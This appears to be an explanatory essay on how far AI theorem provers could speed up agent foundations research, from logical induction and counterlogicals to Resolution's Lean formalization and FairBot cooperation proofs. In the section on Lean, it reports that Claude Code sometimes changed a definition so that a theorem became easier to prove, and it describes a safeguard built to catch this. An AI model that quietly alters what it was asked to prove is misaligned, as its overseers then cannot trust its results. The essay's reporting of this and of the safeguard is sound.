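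The unit distance conjecture is the best example so far of people reusing an AI proof. Mathematicians improved the result within weeks, then applied related techniques to another old conjecture. This is stronger evidence of understanding than a clearer account of the proof would be, because they had to adapt the ideas to a different question. Alpöge and Buckmaster's stronger Navier–Stokes result in November is weaker evidence, since they already had their own approach and may not have got the ideas for it from OpenAI.

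The original disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long and used a branch of mathematics that experts already knew well. We should not expect people to check 1,147 pages on Yang–Mills, or 17 million lines on the Riemann hypothesis, as quickly. Human proofs can also take a long time to check. After Grigori Perelman posted the last part of his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, other mathematicians needed about three years to publish complete accounts of it.

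AI could shorten this wait as well. Within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups were using AI agents to turn it into readable documents. But as Hansen's team points out, someone still has to check that an English version faithfully describes the Lean proof, and a readable document does not show that anyone has learned the method.

Suppose a problem would once have taken 50 years to prove, one year to check and four years to understand well enough to reuse the method. If AI cuts the proof and the check to a month in total, someone who needs only the answer gets it about 600 times sooner. Someone who needs the method still waits just over four years instead of 55, which is about 13 times faster. If a clear explanation arrives within another three weeks, that wait falls to less than two months. MIRI's researchers proved theorems mainly to become less confused about agency, so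 their timeline has to include the time it takes to understand a proof.

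## Where does the time go in agent foundations research?

The argument from past problems starts from the premise that the open problems of agent foundations resemble foundational problems in mathematics and logic. The field now has enough of a record to test this. Work on one of its problems can pass through four stages:

1. Someone notices an informal puzzle.
2. Researchers list the properties that a good answer should have.
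3. Someone finds a definition with those properties.
4. Researchers prove theorems about the definition.

Stages 1 to 3 are formulation, and stage 4 is resolution. Bergal's half-life covers only stage 4, which is also where AI systems have helped mathematicians most. Whether AI-assisted mathematics makes the historical pace a bad guide for agent foundations therefore depends on how much of its time the field spends on stage 4.

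### How far the main problems have got

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff wrote about "tiling agents", idealized agents that build successors of the same design, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Such an agent cannot prove that a successor with the same axioms reasons soundly. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle, after Löb's theorem. The agent can avoid it by giving its successor weaker axioms than its own, but then the axioms get weaker with each generation.

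In 2017 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published functional decision theory. It recommends that an idealized agent choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. For example, if two copies of a program play a game against each other, each copy should take into account that the other will make the same move. To apply the theory, we need to know what would follow if a program gave an output that it does not give. This is an example of a counterlogical, a question about what would follow if a false logical or mathematical claim were true.

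*Embedded Agency* (2018) is mainly a survey of puzzles. Scott Garrabrant then proposed two new frameworks. His Cartesian frames (2020) start from a table in which each row is an option for the agent, each column is an option for the environment, and each cell is the resulting world. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* explains that the usual model assumes a lasting agent and environment with a fixed channel between them, whereas in Cartesian frames the boundary depends on how someone chooses to divide the situation. Garrabrant's finite factored sets (2021) describe a set of possible worlds as a combination of independent factors, much as a playing card combines a rank and a suit. He proved a theorem connecting this structure with statistical independence, and used the structure to define what it means for one variable to come before another.

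| Work | Year | Furthest stage | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiling agents | 2013 | 4 for the obstacle, 2 for a way past it | An agreed definition of justified trust |
| Logical induction | 2016 | 4 | An efficient method |
| Functional decision theory | 2017 | 3, with a gap | A general account of counterlogicals |
| Embedded agency | 2018 | 1 or 2 for most of its puzzles | Definitions |
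| Cartesian frames | 2020 | 4 | An agreed list from stage 2 |
| Finite factored sets | 2021 | 4 | An agreed list from stage 2 |

The placements are matters of judgement, and the last two rows show that researchers can skip a stage. Garrabrant's frameworks have exact definitions and theorems, but researchers have not agreed on what a theory of embedded agency must do, so it is hard to say how much of the original puzzle the theorems solve.

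### Logical uncertainty: what researchers wanted

Logical induction is the only work in the table that went through all four stages in order. It deals with logical uncertainty, which Soares and Fallenstein illustrated with the ball and the box of ramps.

An example from arithmetic shows why ordinary probability theory fails here. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "if 1 + 1 = 2, then the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" is also true, because an "if" statement with a true conclusion is always true. Probability theory requires the conclusion of a true "if" statement to be at least as probable as its condition, so the reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without having calculated it.

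Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, trace the recognition of this problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950. They write that a major obstacle was that "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution". Researchers had instead listed properties that a good reasoner should have, and Garrabrant and colleagues collected 17 of them. The list included the following:

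- A computer can carry out the method.
- With unlimited time, the reasoner's beliefs become logically consistent.
- If the reasoner knows that a program cannot output both 0 and 1, its probabilities for the two outputs add up to no more than 1, even before it can run the program.
- If it has no quick way to predict the digits of π, it gives a probability of about 10 per cent to a distant digit being a 7.
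- It expects its future beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones.
- Nobody can reliably take money from it by betting against it.

### The attempts that failed

In 1964 Haim Gaifman defined what it means for probabilities over logical sentences to be consistent. His definition gives little guidance for a reasoner who hasn't finished thinking. Ian Hacking in 1967 and Paul Christiano in 2014 proposed applying the rule about implications only to those the reasoner has proved. That removes the absurd certainty about π, but leaves open what probabilities the reasoner should use before it has a proof.

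Betting arguments looked promising because they already supported ordinary probability theory. A "Dutch book" is a set of bets that guarantees a loss for the person who accepts them. In 1937 Bruno de Finetti used Dutch books to argue that rational beliefs must follow the laws of probability. But a bookmaker who knows a logical fact that the reasoner doesn't can always construct a Dutch book, so only a reasoner who knew every logical fact would be safe. Hacking and later Ellery Eells called for a weaker condition, but neither found one that worked.

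In 2013 Marcus Hutter and three colleagues defined a way of assigning probabilities that had many of the desired properties. The same year, Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no computer program can even approximate it. They also proved that some of the desired properties conflict. One is that a reasoner who sees more and more examples of a universal claim, such as "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", should approach certainty that the claim is true. No computable method can have that property, become logically consistent in the limit, and also avoid certainty about claims that nobody has proved or disproved.

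Most of these proposals failed because they gave the wrong definition or covered only part of the problem. Researchers were not stuck trying to prove a statement they already knew was the right one.

### The logical induction criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues found a version of the betting condition that a computer can satisfy. They treat the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50 per cent. Each day, a growing list of proved theorems rules out some possibilities, and traders buy and sell shares at the reasoner's prices.

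Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever. A trader who buys one share a day gains 50 cents on each share once the theorem appears on the list, so the profit grows without limit. A trader can also profit without knowing which claims are true. If "φ or ψ" has a proof but neither φ nor ψ does, a trader can buy ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents. The shares cost $5 in total and must be worth at least $10, because at least one of the claims is true.

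A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit and its possible gains do not. More exactly, let T₁, T₂, … be its trades, and consider the values

W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ)

for every day *n* and every assignment W of true and false to sentences that is consistent, by the rules of "and", "or" and "not", with the theorems proved by day *n*. The trader exploits the market if these values have a lower limit but no upper limit.

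The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. "Efficiently computable" means that the time a trader needs to work out its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A reasoner that meets the criterion is a logical inductor. A bookmaker who knows every logical fact could still beat it, but the criterion avoids the trouble with de Finetti's condition because it doesn't require a reasoner to withstand bookmakers with unlimited computing power.

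Garrabrant and colleagues also require each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so that the market can handle self-referential sentences. Without this restriction, a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents would have no stable price, because traders should buy if the price is below 50 cents and sell if it is 50 cents or more. Continuity ensures that a trader that buys at a low price and sells at a high one does neither at some price in between.

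### Why a logical inductor exists

A definition is useless if nothing can satisfy it. The proof that logical inductors exist describes an algorithm that builds one:

1. Take a single trader. Each day, its orders are a continuous function of the prices. Define an adjustment that raises the price of any share the trader would buy and lowers the price of any share it would sell, without going above $1 or below $0.
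2. Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays the same under this adjustment. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that already cost nothing. It cannot make a profit from either.
3. List all the efficient traders, and give each a budget so that it cannot run up unlimited losses. Combine them into one large trader, bringing in more of them each day. The large trader exploits the market if any efficient trader does.
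4. Set each day's prices against the large trader. Since it cannot exploit the market, no efficient trader can.

In step 2, a computer can only approximate the right prices, so the large trader may make a tiny profit each day, but its total profit stays limited.

Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to have only two of the 17 properties, that it is computable and that efficient traders cannot exploit it. They then proved that ten more follow. For example, a reasoner that kept pricing a $1 bet that a distant digit of π is 7 at 30 cents would lose money to a trader who kept selling. A logical inductor also learns to trust its future beliefs. If it supposes that it will later consider a claim more than 95 per cent likely, it gives the claim a probability of about 95 per cent or more now, unless the claim is paradoxical. This self-trust concerns probabilities and not proofs, so the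 Löbian obstacle does not block it.

The algorithm is far too slow to use, and nobody can compute in advance how long it will take to learn a given pattern. The algorithm also has no method for choosing what to compute next. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result a partial solution.

### How much of the time went on the criterion?

Good described the problem 66 years before anyone solved it. Nobody has recorded how much work went into it, but the last few years of that work are easier to date. *Logical Induction* uses a framework that Demski published in 2012. In April 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues were still posting separate answers to parts of the problem, one about statistical patterns and one about approximate consistency. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) announced the criterion, the algorithm and the proofs together on 12 September.

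So the final stretch took about four years. If Garrabrant and colleagues found the criterion after the April papers, they spent at most five months on the existence proof and the theorems, which fill most of a paper of more than 120 pages. Instant proofs would then have sped up this stretch by a factor of only about 1.1. The estimate is rough because it relies on publication dates, and an early draft of the criterion may be older than the April papers. But the main tool in the existence proof, Brouwer's theorem, was already about a century old, and researchers had lacked something to apply it to.

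This history is more like that of probability or computation, where people also spent most of the time finding a definition, than that of Fermat's Last Theorem. Premise 1 is therefore partly right, but it supports a different reference class from the one Bergal measured. A single case cannot show how long such problems usually take, especially one that stands out because it succeeded.

### What would follow from a falsehood?

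The sixteenth property on the list was that a good reasoner should give reasonable answers about counterlogicals, which are statements about what would follow if something logically impossible were true. *Logical Induction* illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. In 1993 a mathematician could say that if the theorem were false, there would be an elliptic curve without a property called modularity. Now that the theorem has been proved, assuming it is false leads to a contradiction, and in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that 1 equals 2. The 1993 answer seems better, but it is hard to say why.

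Anyone who supposes that the theorem is false and then uses every valid step of reasoning will reach a contradiction. A sensible answer must therefore leave out at least one valid step, and nothing in mathematics determines which. In 1993 nobody had to choose which step to leave out, because nobody had a complete proof. An idealized agent that has already proved which action it will take can't rely on that kind of ignorance, which is why the agent with the two banknotes has a problem.

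A logical inductor may well have reasonable beliefs about a false claim before the claim is disproved, but Garrabrant and colleagues could not guarantee this. In the limit, the inductor gives the claim a probability of zero, and its probabilities conditional on that claim need not make sense.

People could recognize many right answers about logical uncertainty before they had a theory of it. For example, nearly everyone would give a 10 per cent probability to an unknown digit of π being 7. For counterlogicals, the only requirement on the list is that the answers be "reasonable", and philosophers and decision theorists disagree about what that means. Work on counterlogicals has been stuck between stages 1 and 2, where a theorem prover can't take over because nobody can say what theorem it should prove.

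### Ill-defined or intractable?

In the September 2026 LessWrong forum thread *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, the participant who complained about ill-defined problems called many of the field's problems "either ill-defined or too hard to be tractable". His ill-defined problems include counterlogicals and ontology identification, the task of finding which parts of a reasoner's model of the world correspond to the things people care about.

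His other complaint is about problems that already have precise statements. Agent foundations has involved proofs about computer programs since the work on tiling agents. Programs are so complicated and varied that most general questions about them are intractable, and researchers in computability theory make progress by looking for areas with more structure. He concludes that people need to formalize the problems so that they are tractable but still relevant to AI. These aims can conflict, since a researcher who adds assumptions to make a theorem provable may end up with an idealized agent that resembles no real system.

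AI systems that prove theorems might help with the intractable problems, because researchers have so far judged difficulty by what people can do. But these systems cannot remove all the difficulty, because Turing proved that no general method can predict what programs do.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote *Logical Induction*, is more pessimistic in the same thread. He does not think it is feasible to point newcomers at the parts of the alignment problem that matter. In his view, the work requires people to tolerate unresolved questions for years and to treat even their main assumptions as provisional, and few seem inclined to. He says he may be deluded. If he is right, adding mathematicians or AI provers would help little with the earliest stage, where he thinks most of the difficulty is.

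### Questions that are already precise

The complaint does not apply to the whole field. In her learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy tries to state alignment problems in terms of learning theory, the mathematics of what a learner can achieve with limited data and computation. In 2020 she and Alex Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, which addresses the problem that an idealized agent cannot store a complete model of a world larger than itself.

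In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, each hypothesis assigns a probability to everything that might happen. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is, roughly, a whole set of probability distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, an idealized agent could learn that every second digit in a stream is 0 without having a theory of the other digits. The agent then chooses the policy with the best expected result in the worst case the hypothesis allows.

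Regret is the difference between what a learner achieves and what it could have achieved if it had known the right hypothesis from the start. For a given class of hypotheses, a researcher can try to prove or disprove that some algorithm makes the average regret shrink to zero, and can study how fast it shrinks and how much computation the algorithm needs. MIRI considered infra-Bayesianism interesting mainly because it seemed to apply to many of the field's problems, including decision theory and how an agent reasons about itself.

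John Wentworth and David Lorell's work on natural latents is precise in a similar way. They want to know when two reasoners with different models of the world will nevertheless share a concept. Suppose that two people each see a long series of tosses of the same biased coin. The coin's bias is a natural latent because it meets two conditions:

- Once we know the bias, one person's tosses tell us nothing more about the other's.
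- Either person's tosses are enough to work out the bias, at least approximately.

Information theory provides a way to measure how far a variable is from meeting each condition. Suppose some variable nearly meets both. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell asked whether there must then be a variable that nearly meets both and is also almost completely determined by the data. This is an ordinary mathematical conjecture, and an AI system can work on it without first settling what a concept is.

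There is demand for such problems. A mathematician in the LessWrong thread says that a new organisation called Resolution has stopped taking applications for its learning theory team because too many people applied. Another participant has just released more than 100 pages of open problems, divided into eight research agendas. However, language models generated them, and nobody has shown that the answers would matter.

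Solving a precise problem may still leave the hardest part undone. In the discussion of *Idealized Agents Are Approximate Causal Mirrors*, one participant says that the hard part is usually connecting an abstract framework to reality, for example by writing code that applies it to a large collection of text. He hopes to be able to hire large numbers of mathematicians and engineers by about 2030, after he has dealt with the main theoretical difficulties. AI has accelerated the work he would hire them to do, but that work comes near the end of his plan. Altair's essay *Agent foundations* explains that mathematicians don't usually have to connect their work to reality, because a theorem can be good mathematics without describing anything real.

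### How proofs help people find definitions

Faster proofs could also speed up stages 2 and 3, because researchers use proofs to test definitions. In logical uncertainty, Sawin and Demski's theorem ruled out Hutter and colleagues' proposal within about a year, and showed that nobody should look for a definition with all 17 properties. The paradoxical sentence about its own price showed that traders must respond continuously, a requirement the algorithm depends on. In decision theory, a short argument from Löb's theorem showed that a natural rule for choosing between two banknotes can pick the smaller one. If an AI system had produced each of these objections within an hour of someone proposing the definition, researchers would have spent less time on definitions that fail.

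How much time AI provers would have saved depends on how long researchers spent testing bad definitions and how long they spent without any definition to test. Nobody has measured either. MIRI wrote in 2020 that progress often stalls because researchers are "using the wrong lenses for thinking about problems", or because they lack a simple formalism for testing their intuitions. An AI prover can test a formalism once someone has written it down, but it helps much less when researchers are looking at the problem in the wrong way.

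Counterlogicals are a difficult case even for this kind of help. A prover can show that a proposed definition lacks some property, but this counts against the definition only if people want the property. Researchers could still use a prover to work out the consequences of many proposals, and might recognize some of those consequences as absurd. They could then use these judgments to develop a list of desirable properties.

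### Why MIRI stepped back

Agent foundations was MIRI's main focus from 2013 until 2017, when it moved to a more engineering-heavy programme that it mostly kept private. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this later programme had "largely failed". That judgement did not cover agent foundations, and the same statement lists two pieces of agent foundations research, Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism, as MIRI's most interesting public work of the year.

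Soares was unsure whether the private programme had failed because of poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or flaws in the theory. One reason for giving it up was its slow pace. He thought alignment researchers were working to a deadline and should try something else if a project was moving too slowly to meet it.

MIRI applied the same reasoning to the whole field in January 2024, when it made public policy and communication its main priorities. It considered alignment research very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and in an autumn 2023 poll that most of its researchers answered, the median estimate for the arrival of AGI was nine years away. Politicians and the public had also taken the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected, so an international agreement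 to halt the most advanced AI research seemed less hopeless. The agent foundations team had stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and MIRI had not tried to expand it.

In June 2024 MIRI announced that its agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (abramdemski, 2024) wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had not yet found new funding. By December, MIRI (2024) was saying that work on alignment "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster", though it still supported some research. A MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, later called the team "a slam dunk at the time" and credited it with ideas that many AI researchers now use to discuss agency.

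In these statements, which date from before AI systems could prove famous conjectures, MIRI's leaders compared the field's pace with a deadline and did not cite the history of mathematics. The statements are good evidence that experienced researchers found progress slow, but not that proving theorems was the slow part.

One commenter on the January 2024 announcement thought MIRI was giving up too early. By the commenter's count, only about 10 to 20 people had ever developed their own approach to alignment, and many of them shared the same assumptions. The commenter also cited Newton, Darwin and Einstein as examples of sudden conceptual progress, and suggested that someone could solve alignment within ten years. These examples show only that sudden progress is possible. The small number of people is a better argument, because a problem that 20 people have failed to solve in 20 years may be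 very hard, or it may just need more people who look at it differently.

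## Has AI sped up agent foundations and related theory so far?

AI has helped some researchers in agent foundations with searching, coding and routine proofs, but nobody has measured how much this has sped up the field. As of late November 2026, there is no documented case of an AI system resolving a recognized open problem in agent foundations by itself. Most of the direct evidence is a few remarks by researchers, and the best-documented success comes from a neighbouring subject.

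### What researchers report

The most detailed account comes from a theorist who works with David Lorell, one of the two researchers behind natural latents. In early 2026 the theorist wrote that Lorell tried to hand some of their work to a language model at least once a day. The models were most useful as a search engine for known facts relevant to the problem. Occasionally they combined a few of these facts into a proof that was conceptually simple but technically dense. They were "almost always useless" for anything novel, because they strung together relevant-sounding words that made no sense.

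When later asked whether Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, two models from the middle of the year, were any different, the pair reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had dramatically accelerated their coding even before Fable, although its judgement was too poor for them to let it work unsupervised. It was too early to tell whether the two newer models helped with new theory, but both were better at what earlier models already did fairly well.

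These reports come from people who kept trying, so lack of interest doesn't explain their disappointment. But they describe one small team's experience, and they predate GPT-6 Astra and the autumn's proofs. Faster coding also speeds up research only to the extent that coding was slowing it down. If coding took a fifth of the team's time and became ten times faster, their research as a whole would go about 1.2 times faster.

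A better test has begun at Resolution, an alignment research organization that launched in 2026 and aims to automate much of its own work. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who left MIRI when it closed its agent foundations team, have joined a new team there with Jeremy Gillen, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen writes that they joined partly to try speeding up their research with AI, but that it is "not clear" to him how much it will help. Their current projects ask what concepts are, when trust is justified, and how to give game theory better foundations. All three problems still need a lot of work to formulate, so the team will be testing AI on the kind of work where its record is weakest.

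### Does Lean stop invented proofs?

Researchers have had a more basic complaint, that language models make up proofs. Before AI systems were good at proving theorems, a researcher on tiling agents (idealized agents that build successors of the same design) said that AI could help with this work if it made up fewer proofs. The models of the time were worse than useless because they produced answers that looked good at the expense of correctness.

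Lean solves this problem once someone has written the theorem in Lean, since it rejects invented proofs. But the central question about tiling agents is when one agent can justifiably trust another. The researcher suggested testing this by asking whether the first agent wants to modify how the second makes decisions. Someone has to formally define "justifiably" and "want" before Lean can check anything, and a bad definition can make a theorem worthless. For example, if the definition of trust implies that every agent trusts exact copies of itself, it is easy to prove that an agent trusts its copies, but we learn nothing from the proof.

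AI systems sometimes exploit this weakness. In Manifund's *Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean*, a grant proposal, a mathematician reports that Claude Code occasionally changed a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. The proposal includes a safeguard:

1. A person writes the definitions and theorem statements in one Lean file and marks the missing proofs with `sorry`.
2. The person adds some simple lemmas that should hold if the definitions are right.
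3. An AI system writes the proofs in a second file.
4. A program called Comparator checks that the second file proves exactly the statements in the first.

The AI system then can't swap in an easier theorem without someone noticing. The person still has to choose the definitions, and the mathematician admits that the field lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs. The project would start with existing work, such as logical induction and the research of John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy. The funding request is for between $7,000 and $30,000, and the project's page lists no bids.

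### The case for a large speed-up, and the case against

In 2024, after AlphaProof's success at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Kosoy argued that good AI proof assistants, meaning systems that find proofs as well as check them, could "supercharge agent foundations research" and might decide whether it succeeds. She accepted that much of the research is a search for the right formalization. But researchers use proofs to test and improve their definitions, so faster proofs shorten each cycle of testing and revision.

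One reply was that this would help only until researchers had all the proofs they could use and were held up by something else. Another was that research on AI provers would also improve AI reasoning in general, leaving less time before dangerous systems arrived. Kosoy answered that a responsible project could keep its techniques private. The worry about overlap proved correct, since OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture with a general-purpose model. However, that is an argument against building provers, which companies have already done. Researchers in agent foundations can use these provers without making them more powerful.

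Resolution also argues for theory because people can filter automated research more easily when it comes with proofs. Its founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* adds that the most capable AI systems can now make nontrivial theoretical progress. Proofs filter out false claims, but not true claims that don't matter. Researchers in agent foundations would still have to judge which results are relevant, and that could take them longer than the proofs took to produce.

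The main argument against a large speed-up is that formalization doesn't give agent foundations researchers the understanding they want. One sceptic imagined a million-line, machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, divided among 1,000 experts who each made sense of 1,000 lines. We would be more confident in the theorem, but no one would understand the whole argument. The sceptic expected agent foundations researchers to care more about understanding a proof than certifying it, and so to gain little from proof assistants.

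This objection is strongest for long proofs of positive results. Researchers can learn a lot from a short counterexample to a definition, whoever finds it, and in Kosoy's loop they often need such counterexamples. So both sides may be right about different parts of the work.

*Summer 2026*, from MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers, quotes one mentor's rule of thumb that an applicant's fit for agent foundations is roughly proportional to their philosophical skill times their mathematical skill. If research output follows the same rule, doubling someone's mathematical ability with AI would double their output, but someone with almost no philosophical skill would still produce very little. AI would then be most helpful to the few people who are already good at formulation.

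Tsvi Benson-Tilsen doubts that a moderate speed-up would be enough for alignment as a whole. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, he writes that three times all the alignment research he knows of from the past two decades still wouldn't come close to solving the problem. He calls this estimate very rough.

### Formalizing a hard theorem in a week

The closest measured example of AI speeding up theory comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Resolution uses to study how neural networks learn. Many settings of a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, can fit the training data equally well. The theory relates how well a model predicts new data to how much the parameters can change around those settings without making the fit much worse.

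Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, illustrates this with a model that has two parameters, *a* and *b*, each between −1 and 1, and an error of *a*²*b*². The error is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the perfect settings form a cross. An error of *a*² + *b*², by contrast, is zero only when both parameters are zero. Nearly perfect settings, meaning those with an error of at most 0.0001, cover about 5.6 per cent of the square of possible settings in the first case and 0.008 per cent in the second.

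As the permitted error ε shrinks, this area shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. It is 1/2 for the cross and 1 for the single point. For a learner that applies Bayes's rule exactly to *n* examples, the expected error on new data is about

λ / *n*,

so a smaller λ means better predictions. With realistic models the perfect settings can form far more complicated shapes, which makes λ hard to calculate. Resolution of singularities, a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, guarantees a change of coordinates that turns the error near each point into what is essentially a product of powers, like *a*²*b*². The coefficient is then easy to find.

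Resolution took its name partly from this theorem, according to *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*. In October 2026, Resolution announced that it had formalized the theorem in Lean. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders, relays how it did so. A researcher first worked with AI agents on two plans, a short one that people could follow and a 112-page one that closely followed the existing literature and broke the proof into small steps. The researcher then put one AI agent in charge, and that agent started others to work out the mathematics, write the Lean code and check that the project was on track. The agents also used instructions that Resolution had distilled from its earlier formalization projects.

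The work took about a week and produced some 600,000 lines of Lean. Resolution estimates that running the models cost $135,000, or about 23 cents a line. That figure doesn't include the researcher's time or the earlier projects.

People chose the theorem, proved it and, with AI's help, made the plan. AI put an existing proof into a form that other AI systems can build on. It did not lead to an earlier proof of the theorem, because Hironaka had proved it 62 years before. Resolution says it has already used the library to extend parts of singular learning theory, and that it can now automate more of the theory, such as the study of sampling. It hopes this will help it shape how models learn. It has not said how much time the library saved in this later work, which we would need to know to estimate a speed-up in research.

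The change since 2023 is still striking. *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (Irving, November 2023) announced a Lean proof of a single theorem about debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. Irving, now one of Resolution's founders, called it a fairly simple theorem and "a fun exercise to formalize".

Agent foundations could use the same method where it has exact definitions and published proofs. For example, a Lean library for logical induction would let an AI system test a proposed extension against existing results. Researchers couldn't build a comparable library for counterlogicals because they haven't agreed on a definition.

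### New institutes and lists of problems

Several new projects aim to bring mathematicians into AI safety. In September 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, who had won a Fields Medal that summer, founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute with Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley. *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, Jackson's interview with Tsimerman in the Süddeutsche Zeitung, reports that the institute is hiring dozens of theorists and started with $10 million from Coefficient Giving. The Logic reports that it will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with engineers and researchers. The first semester begins in January 2027, so the institute has had no time to produce results.

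The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is closer in spirit to agent foundations because it concentrates on formulation. RESI says its founders have already turned vague concepts into precise definitions in cryptography and other fields, and want to do the same for AI safety. Cryptography is an encouraging precedent, since "secure" was once as vague as "aligned", but it doesn't show that every vague idea can be made precise.

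The Alignment Research Center (ARC) studies heuristic arguments, which resemble proofs but allow a reasoner to assume that two quantities are unrelated until it finds a reason to think otherwise. Kumar (2025) mentions in *contributing to an open problems list* that ARC submitted technical and conceptual questions to a list for an alignment conference. AI provers could start on the technical questions as soon as somebody writes them precisely. The submission doesn't show whether AI has since helped ARC answer any of the questions on either side.

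Mathematician Lionel Levine's Math for AI Safety repository relies much more on AI. Levine began by asking Claude Opus 4 to summarize about 100 papers for a survey. One night in July 2026, Claude Fable wrote about 200 pages of open problems while he slept. He then asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether each problem was still open, precisely stated and plausibly relevant to AI safety. The problems that passed became the repository's first entries. A companion site, the AI Safety Formalization Atlas, collects Lean proofs and verdicts on solutions that people submit.

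AI can already write precise questions in bulk, which is some evidence that it can help formulate problems, but a language model also made the first judgement of whether the questions were relevant. The repository will become more informative if mathematicians build on its problems, or if the Atlas records how many AI systems try and fail to solve.

One of the eight problems in Levine's survey shows what a precise question about agency looks like. Suppose that a hidden condition determines which of two treatments can work. Treatment A can cure a patient only if the condition is present, and treatment B only if it is absent. We change how often the condition occurs and watch which treatment an AI agent chooses. If it switches from B to A when the condition is present in 25 per cent of patients, then at that point it must consider the two equally good:

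0.25 × (A's cure rate) = 0.75 × (B's cure rate).

The agent therefore behaves as if A, when it can work, is three times as effective as B. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that repeating this trick can recover a nearly optimal agent's whole causal model of the part of the world that affects its goal. Their theorem assumes we can observe the agent's exact policy. Levine asks how many experiments we would need if each showed only a single choice.

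An AI system can work on that question today. But the theorem also assumes that we know what the agent wants. If we have to infer its goals and beliefs together, the same behaviour fits many combinations of the two, and we can't prove which one is right without further assumptions. Deciding which assumptions are reasonable is again a problem of formulation.

### A gap in a ten-year-old proof

GPT-5.6 Sol's check of the problem list produced an unexpected result about programs that cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. FairBot is a program that reads its opponent's source code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's. They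 do so because of Löb's theorem, which also leads the idealized agent with the two banknotes to take the five. Let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".

- If S has a proof, each FairBot finds the proof it needs and cooperates, so S is true.
- The formal system can prove this fact about the two programs.
- By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove S.
- Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

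This version of FairBot may search forever, which no real program can do. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Critch studied a FairBot that checks only proofs up to length *k*. If *k* is too small for any proof to fit, both programs defect, but Critch's theorem implies that they cooperate once *k* is large enough.

One question on Levine's list was how large *k* has to be. While checking it, Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof and suggested a repair. Critch corrected one of the theorem's assumptions on 28 July 2026, ten years after the paper first appeared. To calculate *k* for a particular formal system, somebody still has to show first that the corrected assumption holds for that system.

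This is the clearest contribution by an AI system to the agent foundations literature so far. Here an AI system found the fault in a person's proof, the reverse of the old complaint that AI systems invent proofs. Sol found the gap although Levine had asked it only to check a list of problems, so similar checks of the field's other papers might well find more gaps. Those checks would usefully make existing results more reliable, but they wouldn't answer the questions that nobody has managed to state.

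### An open problem solved in 2026

In November, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled what happens when two such programs, DupocBot and CupodBot, play each other, a question that Critch and two co-authors had left open in 2022. DupocBot is FairBot with a limit on proof length, and it defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

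Duclaux and colleagues used a short argument, which they call a transposition argument, based on the fact that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns one program into the other. It assumes that both programs have the same limit, that the formal system proves only true statements, and that it treats the two words alike.

- Suppose DupocBot finds a proof that CupodBot cooperates. DupocBot then cooperates.
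- Swap the two words throughout the proof. The result is an equally long proof that DupocBot defects.
- Since the system proves only true statements, DupocBot must both cooperate and defect, which is impossible.
- So DupocBot finds no proof, and it defects. By the same reasoning, CupodBot finds no proof either, and it cooperates.

Duclaux and colleagues also formalized their framework in Lean, including a version of Critch's theorem. Levine describes an automated pipeline that writes Lean proofs that pairs of programs cooperate. The team acknowledges using generative AI tools, but this doesn't show that AI found the transposition argument, so the result is not a clear case of AI resolving an open problem. The problem also resembles the neglected Erdős problems more than the resistant ones. It was four years old, few people work on the subject, and the idea behind the answer fits in a few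 lines.

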